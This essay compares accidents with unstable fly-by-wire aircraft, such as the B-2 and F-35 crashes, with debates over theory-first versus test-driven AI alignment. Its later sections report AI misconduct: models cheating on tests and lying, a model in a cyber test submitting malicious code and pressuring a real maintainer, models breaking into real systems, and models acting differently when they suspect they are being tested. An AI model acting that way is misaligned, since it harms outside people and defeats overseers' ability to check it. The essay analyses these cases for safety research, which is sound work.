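
dx/dt = p·x − k·(x + b).

If k is greater than p, the aircraft settles at

x = −k·b/(k − p).

The sensor error doesn't affect whether the loop is stable, so an aircraft can have excellent stability margins and still settle at the wrong attitude. If the gain is twice the growth rate p, the attitude error is twice the sensor error. In a naturally stable airframe, p is negative and the attitude error is smaller than the sensor error. Many control laws also include an integrator, which removes the magnification but leaves an attitude error as large as the sensor error.

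Comparing the sensors had exposed the fault, because the three wet ones disagreed with the other 21, but recalibration then hid the disagreement. Some technicians had known since 2006 to dry the sensors with the heaters before recalibrating, but the technique was not in the manual and not everyone had learned it.

Maintenance staff and supervisors thought the calibration was a harmless altimeter adjustment. To understand how the calibration affected flight control, investigators had to consult design engineers who had left the B-2 programme more than ten years earlier. Engineers could have found the hazard on a ground rig by calibrating wet sensors, drying them and watching the computed angle of attack.

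The air force stopped B-2 flights for 53 days and adjusted the flight-control systems, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported before the investigation ended. The air force later added the heating step and further inspections to its procedures. The head of the investigation said the board had found no inherent flaw in the design or the flight controls. That is generous, because routine maintenance could give the computers a false angle of attack without leaving a warning on the display.

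### The F-35 that switched sources too often

On 19 October 2022, an F-35A landing at Hill flew through the wake of the F-35 ahead of it for about three seconds. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023) describes how this disturbance disabled a working control system.

The F-35's control laws use a built-in model of the aircraft to calculate how far to move each surface. The model relies on air data, mainly from a probe on each side of the nose. In the wake, the software rejected data from the left probe, then repeatedly rejected and accepted data from the right one. Each time, it switched between its primary and backup estimates of the flight condition.

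The software added a smoothing value at each switch to keep the controls from jerking. The value normally faded over four seconds, which was enough for a single switch. But the aircraft switched again before the earlier values had faded, so they accumulated.

A worked example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each switch adds an error of 10 degrees in the same direction, which fades steadily over four seconds. Six switches half a second apart would then produce an error of

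10 × (1 + 0.875 + 0.75 + 0.625 + 0.5 + 0.375) ≈ 41 degrees.

In the real accident, the computed angle of attack differed from the true one by more than 40 degrees. The control surfaces made large, rapid movements suited to a flight condition the aircraft was not in. The pilot selected full afterburner to abort the landing, but the aircraft slid sideways and rolled left. He ejected about 200 feet above the ground.

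The board named the air-data errors as the cause and the pilot's spacing as a contributing factor. Local rules required 9,000 feet between landing aircraft in those winds, and he was 3,000 to 4,000 feet behind the aircraft ahead. Another pilot in the formation had listened to the weather broadcast but had not passed on its wake turbulence warning. The board also criticised the F-35's general operating manual, which called for more spacing when pilots expected wake turbulence but gave no distance. The F-16's manual required at least 6,000 feet.

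Wider spacing makes the trigger less likely, but the smoothing values could still accumulate if something else disturbed the probes. The board knew of no earlier case in more than 600,000 F-35 flight hours, although pilots regularly flew through wakes.

Testers could have found this fault without wake turbulence. After the accident, investigators made the F-35 simulator at Hill, which could not simulate a wake, reject the left probe and intermittently reject the right one. The simulated aircraft went out of control every time. The AFTI/F-16 team had found many faults about 40 years earlier by making components fail in pairs. To expose this fault, the second failure also had to come and go within seconds. A test that simply disconnected both probes would have missed the accumulation.

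### The F-35 whose computers registered a landing

On 28 January 2025, another F-35A crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska after its computers switched to ground operation while it was still flying. The air force's accident board found that water had contaminated the hydraulic fluid in the landing gear and frozen. The nose gear jammed at an angle, and the pilot discussed the problem by radio with engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, for most of an hour.

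The pilot then made two touch-and-go landings to try to straighten the nose wheel. After the second, ice kept the main landing-gear struts from extending properly, and the sensors indicated that the aircraft's weight was on its wheels. The control system switched to its laws for ground operation, and the F-35 became uncontrollable. The pilot ejected and survived.

Duplicate weight sensors are little help when the same ice affects all of them. A check against an independent measurement, such as height above the ground, might have exposed the error. Lockheed Martin had warned in 2024 that extreme cold could cause these sensors to give false readings and make the aircraft hard to control. The board concluded that the people on the call would probably have advised against the second touch-and-go if they had consulted that guidance. It also criticised how the unit had managed its hydraulic fluid.

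### What airliner statistics add

Most fly-by-wire airliners have naturally stable airframes, so their records provide little evidence about stabilising an unstable one. They provide better evidence about computers that stop pilots from exceeding safe limits.

The Flight Test Safety Committee talk, given by a speaker who had worked for Airbus, included a chart of the company's fatal accident rates up to about 2010. The rate for its older wide-bodied aircraft, the A300 and A310 families, stayed roughly flat. The rate for its fly-by-wire aircraft fell sharply after several early A320 accidents, while their flying hours grew. The speaker credited protective flight controls.

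The chart includes fatal accidents of every kind, not just loss-of-control accidents. Newer airliners also had better engines and warning equipment, and the older aircraft may have moved to different airlines as they aged. The chart is consistent with a benefit from fly-by-wire, but it can't separate any such benefit from the effects of these other differences.

A flight trial in 1999 gives more direct evidence of how the protection can help. Pilots in an Airbus A330 compared two ways of escaping from terrain. In one, they raised the nose at about 3 degrees a second, as airlines then recommended for all types. In the other, they pulled the stick fully back and relied on the computer to prevent a stall, which raised the nose at about 6 degrees a second. The aircraft spent 5.3 seconds below its starting height with the full pull and 7.8 seconds with the gentler one. By the time the aircraft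 had regained its starting height with the gentler pull, the full pull would have put it 115 feet higher.

Air France flight 447 lost this protection in 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors for about a minute, and the control system switched to a mode that did not prevent a stall. The confused crew held the nose up, and the A330 stalled and fell into the Atlantic. Unlike the B-2's computers, the A330's computers detected that their data were unreliable and gave the pilots more control. Designers can choose that response when the airframe is stable, but an unstable aircraft's computers must keep controlling it with whatever data they have.

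### How much the loss rates can establish

Several changes could explain the F-16's improvement. Officials in its programme credited new equipment and procedures, especially the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's projected path with a map of the terrain and briefly takes control if a crash is imminent. It prevents accidents in which the controls work properly but the pilot has lost consciousness or become disoriented. Better engines, better training and less dangerous missions would also lower the accident total.

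Accident rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to control laws. US military rates generally increased from 2020 to 2024, and in 2026 the Pentagon set up a task force to study them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. PBS News' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* listed heavier operational demands, riskier aircraft and less flying time because of the pandemic among the possible causes.

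Comparing fleets' total losses would reveal a rare control fault only after an enormous amount of flying. Suppose two fleets are identical except for a control fault that raises one fleet's loss rate from 3 to 3.1 aircraft per 100,000 hours. Each fleet would have to fly about 230 million hours to show the difference at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The US F-16 fleet flew perhaps 11 million in four decades. Investigators need to examine individual crashes to find such a fault.

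Service figures also exclude the designs that engineers changed after crashes during development. A low loss rate may therefore reflect good design, or testing that removed bad designs before they entered service.

If stabilisation failures had caused all 338 F-16 losses, they would have occurred only about once every 32,000 flight hours. The true rate must be lower, because engine failures and collisions destroyed some of those aircraft.

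The F-35's record can be roughly compared with the AFTI/F-16's target of one loss of control in ten million hours. If the F-35 met that target, the chance of at least one such loss in its first 600,000 hours would be about 6 percent. By January 2025 the fleet had flown roughly a million hours and had two such losses, if both the Hill and Eielson crashes are counted. At the target rate, the chance of at least two in that time would be about one in 200. The F-35 may have had a different target, and choosing these two crashes after they happened exaggerates the contrast. Even so, it is hard to believe that the F-35's complete system, including its sensors and switching logic, was as reliable as the AFTI/F-16's designers had hoped theirs would be.

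The result depends on what counts as a failure of stabilisation. The Hill board found that the flight-control system had "operated as designed", and the B-2 board found no inherent flaw in the aircraft's controls. None of the three losses counts if a failure means that a control law did not steady an aircraft despite correct information, but all three count if the definition includes the sensors, calibration and software that supply that information.

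## What the theory-first and iterate-and-test views of alignment can each claim from this record

Both sides of the alignment dispute can find support in the record of unstable aircraft. But the best-known theory-first writers doubt that a good enough theory will arrive in time, and a leading developer that relies on testing admits that its tests are getting harder to trust.

### Why theory-first writers distrust testing

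Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think the problem is when the tests take place. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, divides AI development at the point where an AI becomes able to kill everyone or resist correction. Developers must align the AI before that point, and the alignment must last beyond it, in conditions where nobody has tested it.

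The supplement considers two ways around this. Developers could trick a weaker AI into believing it had a chance to seize power. But that works only on an AI weak enough to fool, and being told about a weapon is different from having built one. Developers could also study the AI's internal workings to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how the AI changes as it grows more capable, and the theory could not be properly tested until the AI had such an opportunity.

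Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as with some space probes, when they have "robust tools, strong predictive theories". They think AI researchers have nothing comparable, and that even a good theory might mislead. Newton's mechanics passed countless tests but would fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. To prevent that failure, a regulator would have had to forbid the flight because of a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, one of the few advance signs. Gera's rule about unexplained differences on the X-29 was a modest version of that kind of caution. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers should stop pushing the frontier of AI forward, not that they should carry on with more theory and fewer tests.

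John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives other reasons why iteration can fail in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. This process fails if they can't see the problem. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, so they write software that fails silently. He thinks training an AI on human approval has the same effect, because it rewards mistakes that people overlook. Iteration also fails if nobody knows what to look for, or if a fault takes decades to appear, as the harm from leaded petrol did. Some goals are also hard to measure. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to win a person's vote, but not how to help that person decide whom they should vote for.

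### Whether to plan only for the worlds where iteration fails

Wentworth concludes from this that researchers should concentrate on the cases where iteration fails, because if iteration works for alignment, people will probably survive anyway.

Let w be the probability that iteration can work. Suppose a year of effort on testing raises the chance of survival by b if it can, and a year of effort on theory raises the chance by a if it can't. Theory is then the better use of the year when

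(1 − w)·a > w·b.

If w is 0.8, theory must be more than four times as effective in its own cases as testing is in the others. Wentworth's argument works at almost any w if b is close to zero, that is, if testing would succeed without much extra effort.

The flight record is evidence against that assumption. Before the Stockholm crash, iteration had revealed the Gripen's hazard and produced a fix. The people in charge knew this but kept flying, and they lost the aircraft. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt making a similar point about AI, that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". Iteration that could work may still fail if people do it badly, so b is probably well above zero. This weakens Wentworth's advice about priorities but not his account of how the loop breaks.

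The record supports that account fairly well. Recalibration hid the B-2's wet sensors, and test pilots on the C-17 stopped complaining once they had learned to compensate for its fast roll. Nobody was trying to deceive anyone in either case. Defenders of iterate-and-test can reply that people eventually found both problems. But they found the B-2's by investigating a crash, and Wentworth worries about failures that cause nothing so obvious until it is too late.

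### What the developers claim for testing

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes that he was nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, were cheating on tests and lying. Simple changes to the training then worked better than he had feared. He expects AI to reach the level of a human alignment researcher through many small improvements, which would let developers update their safeguards with each model.

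Leike does not claim that this will work for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He describes present work as alignment on "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He plans to stop relying on human researchers before the hard part. Developers would build an AI that they have reason to trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, then have it work out how to align its successors. Even if iteration produces such an AI, the AI may still need to develop a theory to align them.

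Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, supports testing for a less hopeful reason. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation to predict how an AI trained in some situations will behave in others. He thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI, so he ranks the ability to check alignment by experiment above the alignment techniques themselves. But he reports that OpenAI's main method of checking, reading the model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share a standard of safety.

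OpenAI is one of the main companies on the iterate-and-test side, but its later statements go further in that direction and also call for rules about when to stop. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *People must remain in control of the future*, from November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

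Anthropic's position is less clear. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out to map the risks and begin a plan to counter them, and rejects the belief that doom is inevitable. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (September 2026) noted that the company had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks.

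### Researchers who fit neither label

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing, does experimental work and thinks the hardest part of alignment is still ahead. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty. If alignment is as hard as building the steam engine, developers can train away each fault as they notice it, but if it is as hard as the Apollo programme, they will need far more preparation. Hubinger thinks the evidence doesn't rule out the harder case, because the faults found in models by then were ones that people could check directly.

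He was most worried about training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, for instance by running a company. Such training could reward an AI for gathering power and hiding its aims. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from this route at 20 to 25 percent, and nearly two years later he wrote that developers had barely begun the kind of training that would test it. The journalist Yashar Ali (2026) reported in September that Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan to solve the problem.

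Hubinger expects developers to need what he calls one-shotting alignment, a way of training that they can trust even when they can't check the result. He would develop it through experiments in which researchers deliberately build models with known faults, learn which kinds of training produce or remove those faults, and use the results to predict what training will do in cases they can't check. The AFTI/F-16 team's deliberate double failures served a similar purpose.

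Other researchers want guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines. Elija Perrier's *Out of Control* (2025) argues that formal optimal control theory, which also supplies one way to design flight control laws, should be central to alignment research. Perrier thinks recent formal work on alignment often fails to generalise as well as the control frameworks for other technologies.

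The aircraft record is encouraging about the verifier and less so about the specification and the world model. Computer-checked proofs have covered large flight programs. But on the AFTI/F-16's flight 44, the code matched a faulty specification, and the ground tests missed the fault because their model had too little sensor noise. Writing down the acceptable outcomes for a general-purpose AI is much harder than specifying flight software, which is close to Wentworth's point about Bob.

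### How writers on AI have used flight so far

Theory-first writers mostly choose space probes as their examples. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes the loss of the Viking 1 lander on Mars. Its engineers had wisely given it a way to receive new software by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no more updates. On this view, being able to make corrections helps, but the project still has only one attempt, just as an aeroplane with wings still has weight. The AFTI/F-16 had a comparable but smaller failure when its backup did not engage on flight 44, but the pilot landed and engineers could inspect the aircraft.

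Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also discusses the probes, and points out that testers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere until the craft enters it. Probes are a better comparison for AI than test aircraft if the first serious failure would be final, but not if developers can expect to lose a few systems and learn from them.

Writers with more faith in iteration prefer the example of aeroplanes. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* presents the Wright brothers as a model. Otto Lilienthal had died after losing control of a glider, so the Wrights worked on control before they added an engine, flew low over soft sand, and sometimes flew their gliders as kites with nobody aboard. The essay credits trial and error, since the available theory was inadequate and often wrong. The example supports the theory-first view nearly as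 well, because the Wrights did much of the work with kites and a wind tunnel to make fewer dangerous flights. A more basic objection is that a capable AI, unlike an aeroplane, might have a reason to behave well during tests and badly later.

Breaking Defense looks for lessons for AI in 120 years of military flight testing, though it concedes that neural networks are more opaque and less predictable than flight control systems. James Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, asks how flying became so safe and counts about 185,000 deaths in civil aviation since powered flight began. Supporters of iteration can cite the safety that airlines eventually achieved. Theory-first writers can cite the deaths that occurred while the industry was learning, in a field where each accident harms a limited number of people. Jan Maciejowski (2024), in *Why is flying so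 safe?*, credits control engineering for that safety, but he is discussing passenger jets, most of which are naturally stable, and not AI.

The safety case is a more direct borrowing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term aim and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

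### Feedback as an answer to getting it right first time

Beren Millidge's *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) comes closest to the subject of flight control. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Millidge thinks alignment theorists have been too pessimistic because they assume that developers must load exactly the right values at the start and hope these survive every later change. He compares this to planning space navigation without the concept of feedback.

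A toy model with invented numbers shows how strong the point is, and what it depends on. Let x be the error in an AI's values, and suppose that each generation multiplies the error of the last by g. Developers measure the error and correct a fraction k of what they see, but a share h of it is hidden from them. Then

next x = [g − k·(1 − h)]·x.

With g = 1.2 and an initial error of 1 percent, the error reaches 38 percent after 20 generations if nobody corrects it. If the developers can see all of it and correct half each time, it shrinks by 30 percent per generation and soon becomes negligible, so they don't need a perfect start. But if 80 percent of the error is hidden, it grows by 10 percent per generation despite their corrections and reaches nearly 7 percent after 20 generations. The error holds steady when 60 percent of it is hidden.

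So in Millidge's argument, the difficulty is in measuring an AI's values rather than in getting the starting values right. Aircraft control loops also depended on accurate sensors, but the X-29's gyroscopes measured pitch rate directly, and nobody has an instrument that measures an AI's values. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that h may jump when the AI becomes able to resist correction.

None of these writers appears to use the record of the unstable fly-by-wire aircraft to decide between theory and iteration, so the arguments below are ones each side could make from that record.

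### What theory-first can claim from the aircraft

Feedback theory existed before the aircraft, and flying the X-29 without it would not have been sensible. Engineers also learned from theory what to measure, including gain margins that no pilot can feel, which answers Wentworth's problem of not knowing what to look for. Calculations had also revealed some of the problems in advance, including the lag from rate limiting, eight years before the first Gripen crash, and the poor handling ratings of the YF-22.

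An advocate of iteration could reply that the theory itself grew out of practice. Harry Nyquist and Hendrik Bode developed much of it at Bell Laboratories in the 1930s and 1940s, for telephone amplifiers. An unstable amplifier howls but hurts nobody, so engineers could fail many times before pilots' lives depended on the mathematics. This history is compatible with the theory-first view, which requires only that understanding come before the dangerous systems. AI researchers could likewise try to build up theory on weak models, but they would need some reason to think that strong models obey the same laws.

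The reply about the flagged failures is more damaging to the case for theory. The YF-22's engineers had reason to doubt their bad ratings, and a warning that nobody can interpret gives that case little support. Similarly, the Bode integral could not show whether the X-29 would be safe with smaller margins.

Theory-first writers have another argument, which I think is their best, though it gives theory less credit. Aircraft designers knew the physics, had a mature theory of feedback and could test almost every part on the ground. The Gripen, the YF-22 and the X-31 still crashed, all after earlier flights had gone well. If people with that much understanding lost aircraft when conditions changed, AI developers with much less should expect to do worse. Iterate-and-test writers can reply that these crashes killed nobody and led to fixes, which is how iteration is supposed to work. That reply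 fails if the first serious AI failure leaves nobody alive to investigate it.

### What iterate-and-test can claim from the aircraft

Engineers repeatedly had to correct their models using flight data, as with the X-29's wing rock and canard loads. The NATO task group found no link between design method and later success, and British Aerospace did well with ordinary classical methods. Someone who thinks alignment researchers spend too long looking for the right formal framework could reasonably cite all this.

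But every team in that comparison used feedback theory. The finding suggests that AI developers needn't wait for the most sophisticated theory, but it doesn't show how they would manage with none. By Pachocki's account, they have almost no theory of generalisation. Fly-by-wire engineers also needed predictions before they could use flight tests to correct them.

The aircraft record most resembles Leike's plan in its use of small steps. *Irretrievability* argues that gradual change does not guarantee safety, since the Mars Observer probe travelled continuously to Mars and was lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. Aviation has a better example in the Gripen, whose behaviour could change abruptly when a smooth increase in stick movement triggered rate limiting. Engineers could have calculated where that change would occur, but this helps the iterate-and-test side only if AI developers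 can do the same for their own systems.

Some people who take iteration seriously doubt how far it can go. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth's essay, explores at length the idea of starting with an AI that mostly accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully improving it until it always does. It still concludes that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

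### Different parts of the aircraft had different histories

Neither slogan fits the whole aircraft, because theory was at a different stage for each part of the problem.

| Part of the problem | What theory offered beforehand | What failures or flights added |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising the airframe | Mature feedback theory | Better aerodynamic data and measured margins |
| Handling by pilots | A few criteria, such as Neal–Smith | Gibson's limits, from the Tornado's oscillation |
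| Rate limits | The added lag, but not how much a pilot could tolerate | Saab's compensated limiters and dedicated research |
| Redundancy logic | Theorems about agreement between faulty computers | Voting on software switches, after flight 44 |
| False sensor data | Effects that engineers could have calculated | New B-2 maintenance procedures, after a crash |

Theory-first writers would want to cite the first row, and the second suits iterate-and-test writers. The last row doesn't suit either side particularly well, because the X-31's engineers didn't need a new theory or a crash to find the danger.

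*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (2026) describes ordinary engineering as a delicate balance of theory and experiment, and suggests that this balance may not be possible with superintelligence. Gibson's work shows the balance well, since he used the Tornado's oscillation to derive limits for aircraft that had not yet flown. Hubinger's proposed science of generalisation would do the same for AI, using deliberately faulty models in place of the Tornado.

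The two sides differ mainly on whether lessons from earlier AIs will carry over to later ones. Gibson's limits carried over to later aircraft because those aircraft obeyed the same physics and had the same kind of pilot. Leike expects each new AI to resemble the last closely enough for lessons to carry over in a similar way, at least until AI can take over the research. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resemblance to end once an AI could get away with disobeying.

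## What made aircraft testing safe, and whether AI testing meets the same conditions

Whether lessons from one AI system hold for the next depends partly on how developers test the systems. Test teams learned a great deal from unstable aircraft while losing few lives, and five conditions helped. Engineers could measure a margin that shrank before the aircraft failed. They advanced in small steps along axes they understood, such as speed and altitude. An airframe behaves the same whether or not anybody is watching it. A failure usually destroyed one aircraft, and the pilot usually had an ejection seat. Somebody on the ground had the authority to stop the test.

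Aviation did not always meet these conditions itself.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Measured margin | X-29 pitch control | Gripen: the lag jumped once the control surfaces reached top speed |
| Small steps on known axes | X-29 speed increases of Mach 0.05 | Shuttle: from an open lake bed to a chosen point on a runway |
| Same behaviour when watched | Airframes in general | C-17: test pilots learned to compensate for the fast roll |
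| Failure confined to one aircraft | YF-22 crash at Edwards | Gripen crash over Stockholm, with injuries on the ground |
| Authority to stop | X-29 rule on unexplained differences | Gripen: displays continued despite a known hazard |

A programme could survive without one of these conditions if the others limited the damage. When the Gripen crashed in Stockholm, several had failed together, and it was largely luck that nobody in the crowd was killed.

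### Risk ratings in place of margins

The X-29's engineers could measure its gain margin in decibels, and they knew what would happen if it reached zero. AI developers have no comparable measure of misalignment, so they write long risk assessments and state the results in words.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company noticed a change and published it, but nobody can say how much further the models would have to go before the rating stopped being "low", or whether another team would have chosen the same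 word.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

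That last doubt is the most serious for anyone who wants to treat the rating as a margin. Turbulence could also distort the X-29's measurements, but it made the aircraft seem less stable than it was, so the error made engineers more cautious. An AI with hidden faults would receive a risk rating that was too low.

If the models are safe because their capabilities are limited, developers need to know how fast those capabilities are growing, and the tests that measure this are becoming less useful. The same blog post reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart. Similarly, an airspeed indicator whose scale ended at 400 knots could not distinguish between higher speeds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed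 that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can hardly settle the question themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it, whereas the X-29 team's stopping rule for gain margin needed no interpretation.

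### A possible measure of what training selects for

New research could give developers something closer to a margin. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, examines why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. Its formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses training pressures as measurable quantities. The team checked the framework on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what will earn reward.

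A much cruder model than the paper's shows why such a measurement would be useful. Let p be the share of runs in which a model shows some bad trait, and suppose that runs with the trait earn slightly more reward. If each stage of training multiplies the odds of the trait by G, then after n stages

p/(1 − p) = Gⁿ × (starting odds).

As long as the trait is rare, its frequency grows exponentially, like a disturbance in an unstable aircraft. The table assumes that the trait first appears in one run in 100,000 and that its odds double at each stage. The last column is the chance that the trait would appear at least once in a test of 300 runs at that stage.

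| Stage | Share of runs with the trait | Chance that 300 runs show it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 9% |
| 8 | 0.26% | 54% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 17 | 57% | nearly 100% |

In this example, ordinary testing would probably reveal the trait by stage 10, seven stages before it appeared in most runs. Developers who could measure G would know much sooner, because they would see the pressure before the trait was common. Falling damping gave flight test engineers the same kind of warning.

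But developers would have to decide which trait to look for and be able to recognise it. If the model showed the trait only outside tests, every entry in the last column would be close to zero. The framework measures how strongly training pushes a model towards a trait, so developers would also have to work out how much of the trait is dangerous, as Gibson did for lag.

### How large a step is safe

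Speed is a good variable to increase in steps during aircraft testing because engineers can calculate how each increase will affect the feedback and decide whether their margin is large enough for it.

OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence would divide AI progress into similar steps. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pachocki had proposed the same measure a week earlier.

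Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position i, then over N words

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ].

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower score is better. Models work with fragments of words, but the arithmetic is the same.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies to use more reinforcement learning.

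The formula supports his first objection, because an average can hide a large change in something rare. Suppose a dangerous skill affects one word in 10,000, and a new model raises the probability of the correct word in those places from 1 percent to 90 percent. The average logarithm changes by ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045, so the perplexity falls by less than 0.05 percent and the two models would be practically identical by this measure.

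The objection about reinforcement learning is more worrying. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without improving its prediction of text, so a company at its perplexity limit could keep increasing capability with the method that safety researchers most associate with cheating and reward-seeking. This would be like a flight-test team agreeing to limit its speed, then moving to higher angles of attack as quickly as it liked.

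A single number such as doubling time was only a rough guide in aviation, too. Flight test teams limited several quantities at once, and AI companies could do the same. Kaplan's objections are stronger against using perplexity alone than against using agreed steps.

Altman and Brockman also propose that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which is a better idea than their yardstick. A test team that stops when its instruments become unreliable doesn't need to know exactly where the danger begins. But the proposal gives no figure for this threshold and names nobody to check it.

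Abrupt changes would remain a problem even with a good measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis that a model's relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Engineers could calculate where the Gripen's response would change, but nobody can calculate the size at which a model will acquire a new ability.

### Whether a model behaves the same in a test

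Tests of AI models tend to look artificial, so a capable model, unlike an airframe, often has plenty of information about whether it is being tested and can adjust its behavior accordingly.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 43 times with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

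Nine runs in 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent for the true rate in that exercise. The institute then replayed the scenario with changes and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In some versions, the institute told the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked just as often, although it often answered that such an attack would be harmful when asked about one separately.

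This result is awkward for both sides of the alignment dispute. The test worked, because testers caught a model misbehaving while they watched it. But anyone who had relied on what the model said about right and wrong would have predicted its actions badly. The model also may not have believed the statement that the person was real.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, and they also stated more often that they were in a test. Suppose a model treats a share a of its runs as tests. If it attacks at rate r₁ in those runs and at rate r₂ in the others, the rate that testers measure is

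a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₂.

A hypothetical model might attack in 2 percent of the runs in which it suspects a test and 25 percent of those in which it thinks the situation is real. If it suspects a test in a fifth of its runs, it attacks in 20.4 percent of all runs. If a later model has the same two rates but suspects a test in four-fifths of its runs, the measured rate drops to 6.6 percent. Researchers can compare the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it does not, but a model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. The institute's newer results could therefore reflect better behaviour, better detection of tests, or both.

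Tests can also make a model behave worse than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. A model that believed those instructions might attack more freely. Anthropic did not think this excused the models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

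A grader can have the same effect as an observer. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that sees how to cheat on a programming test, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the problem honestly. It behaves well as long as it expects somebody to check. A test with a competent grader cannot distinguish this model from one that never considered cheating.

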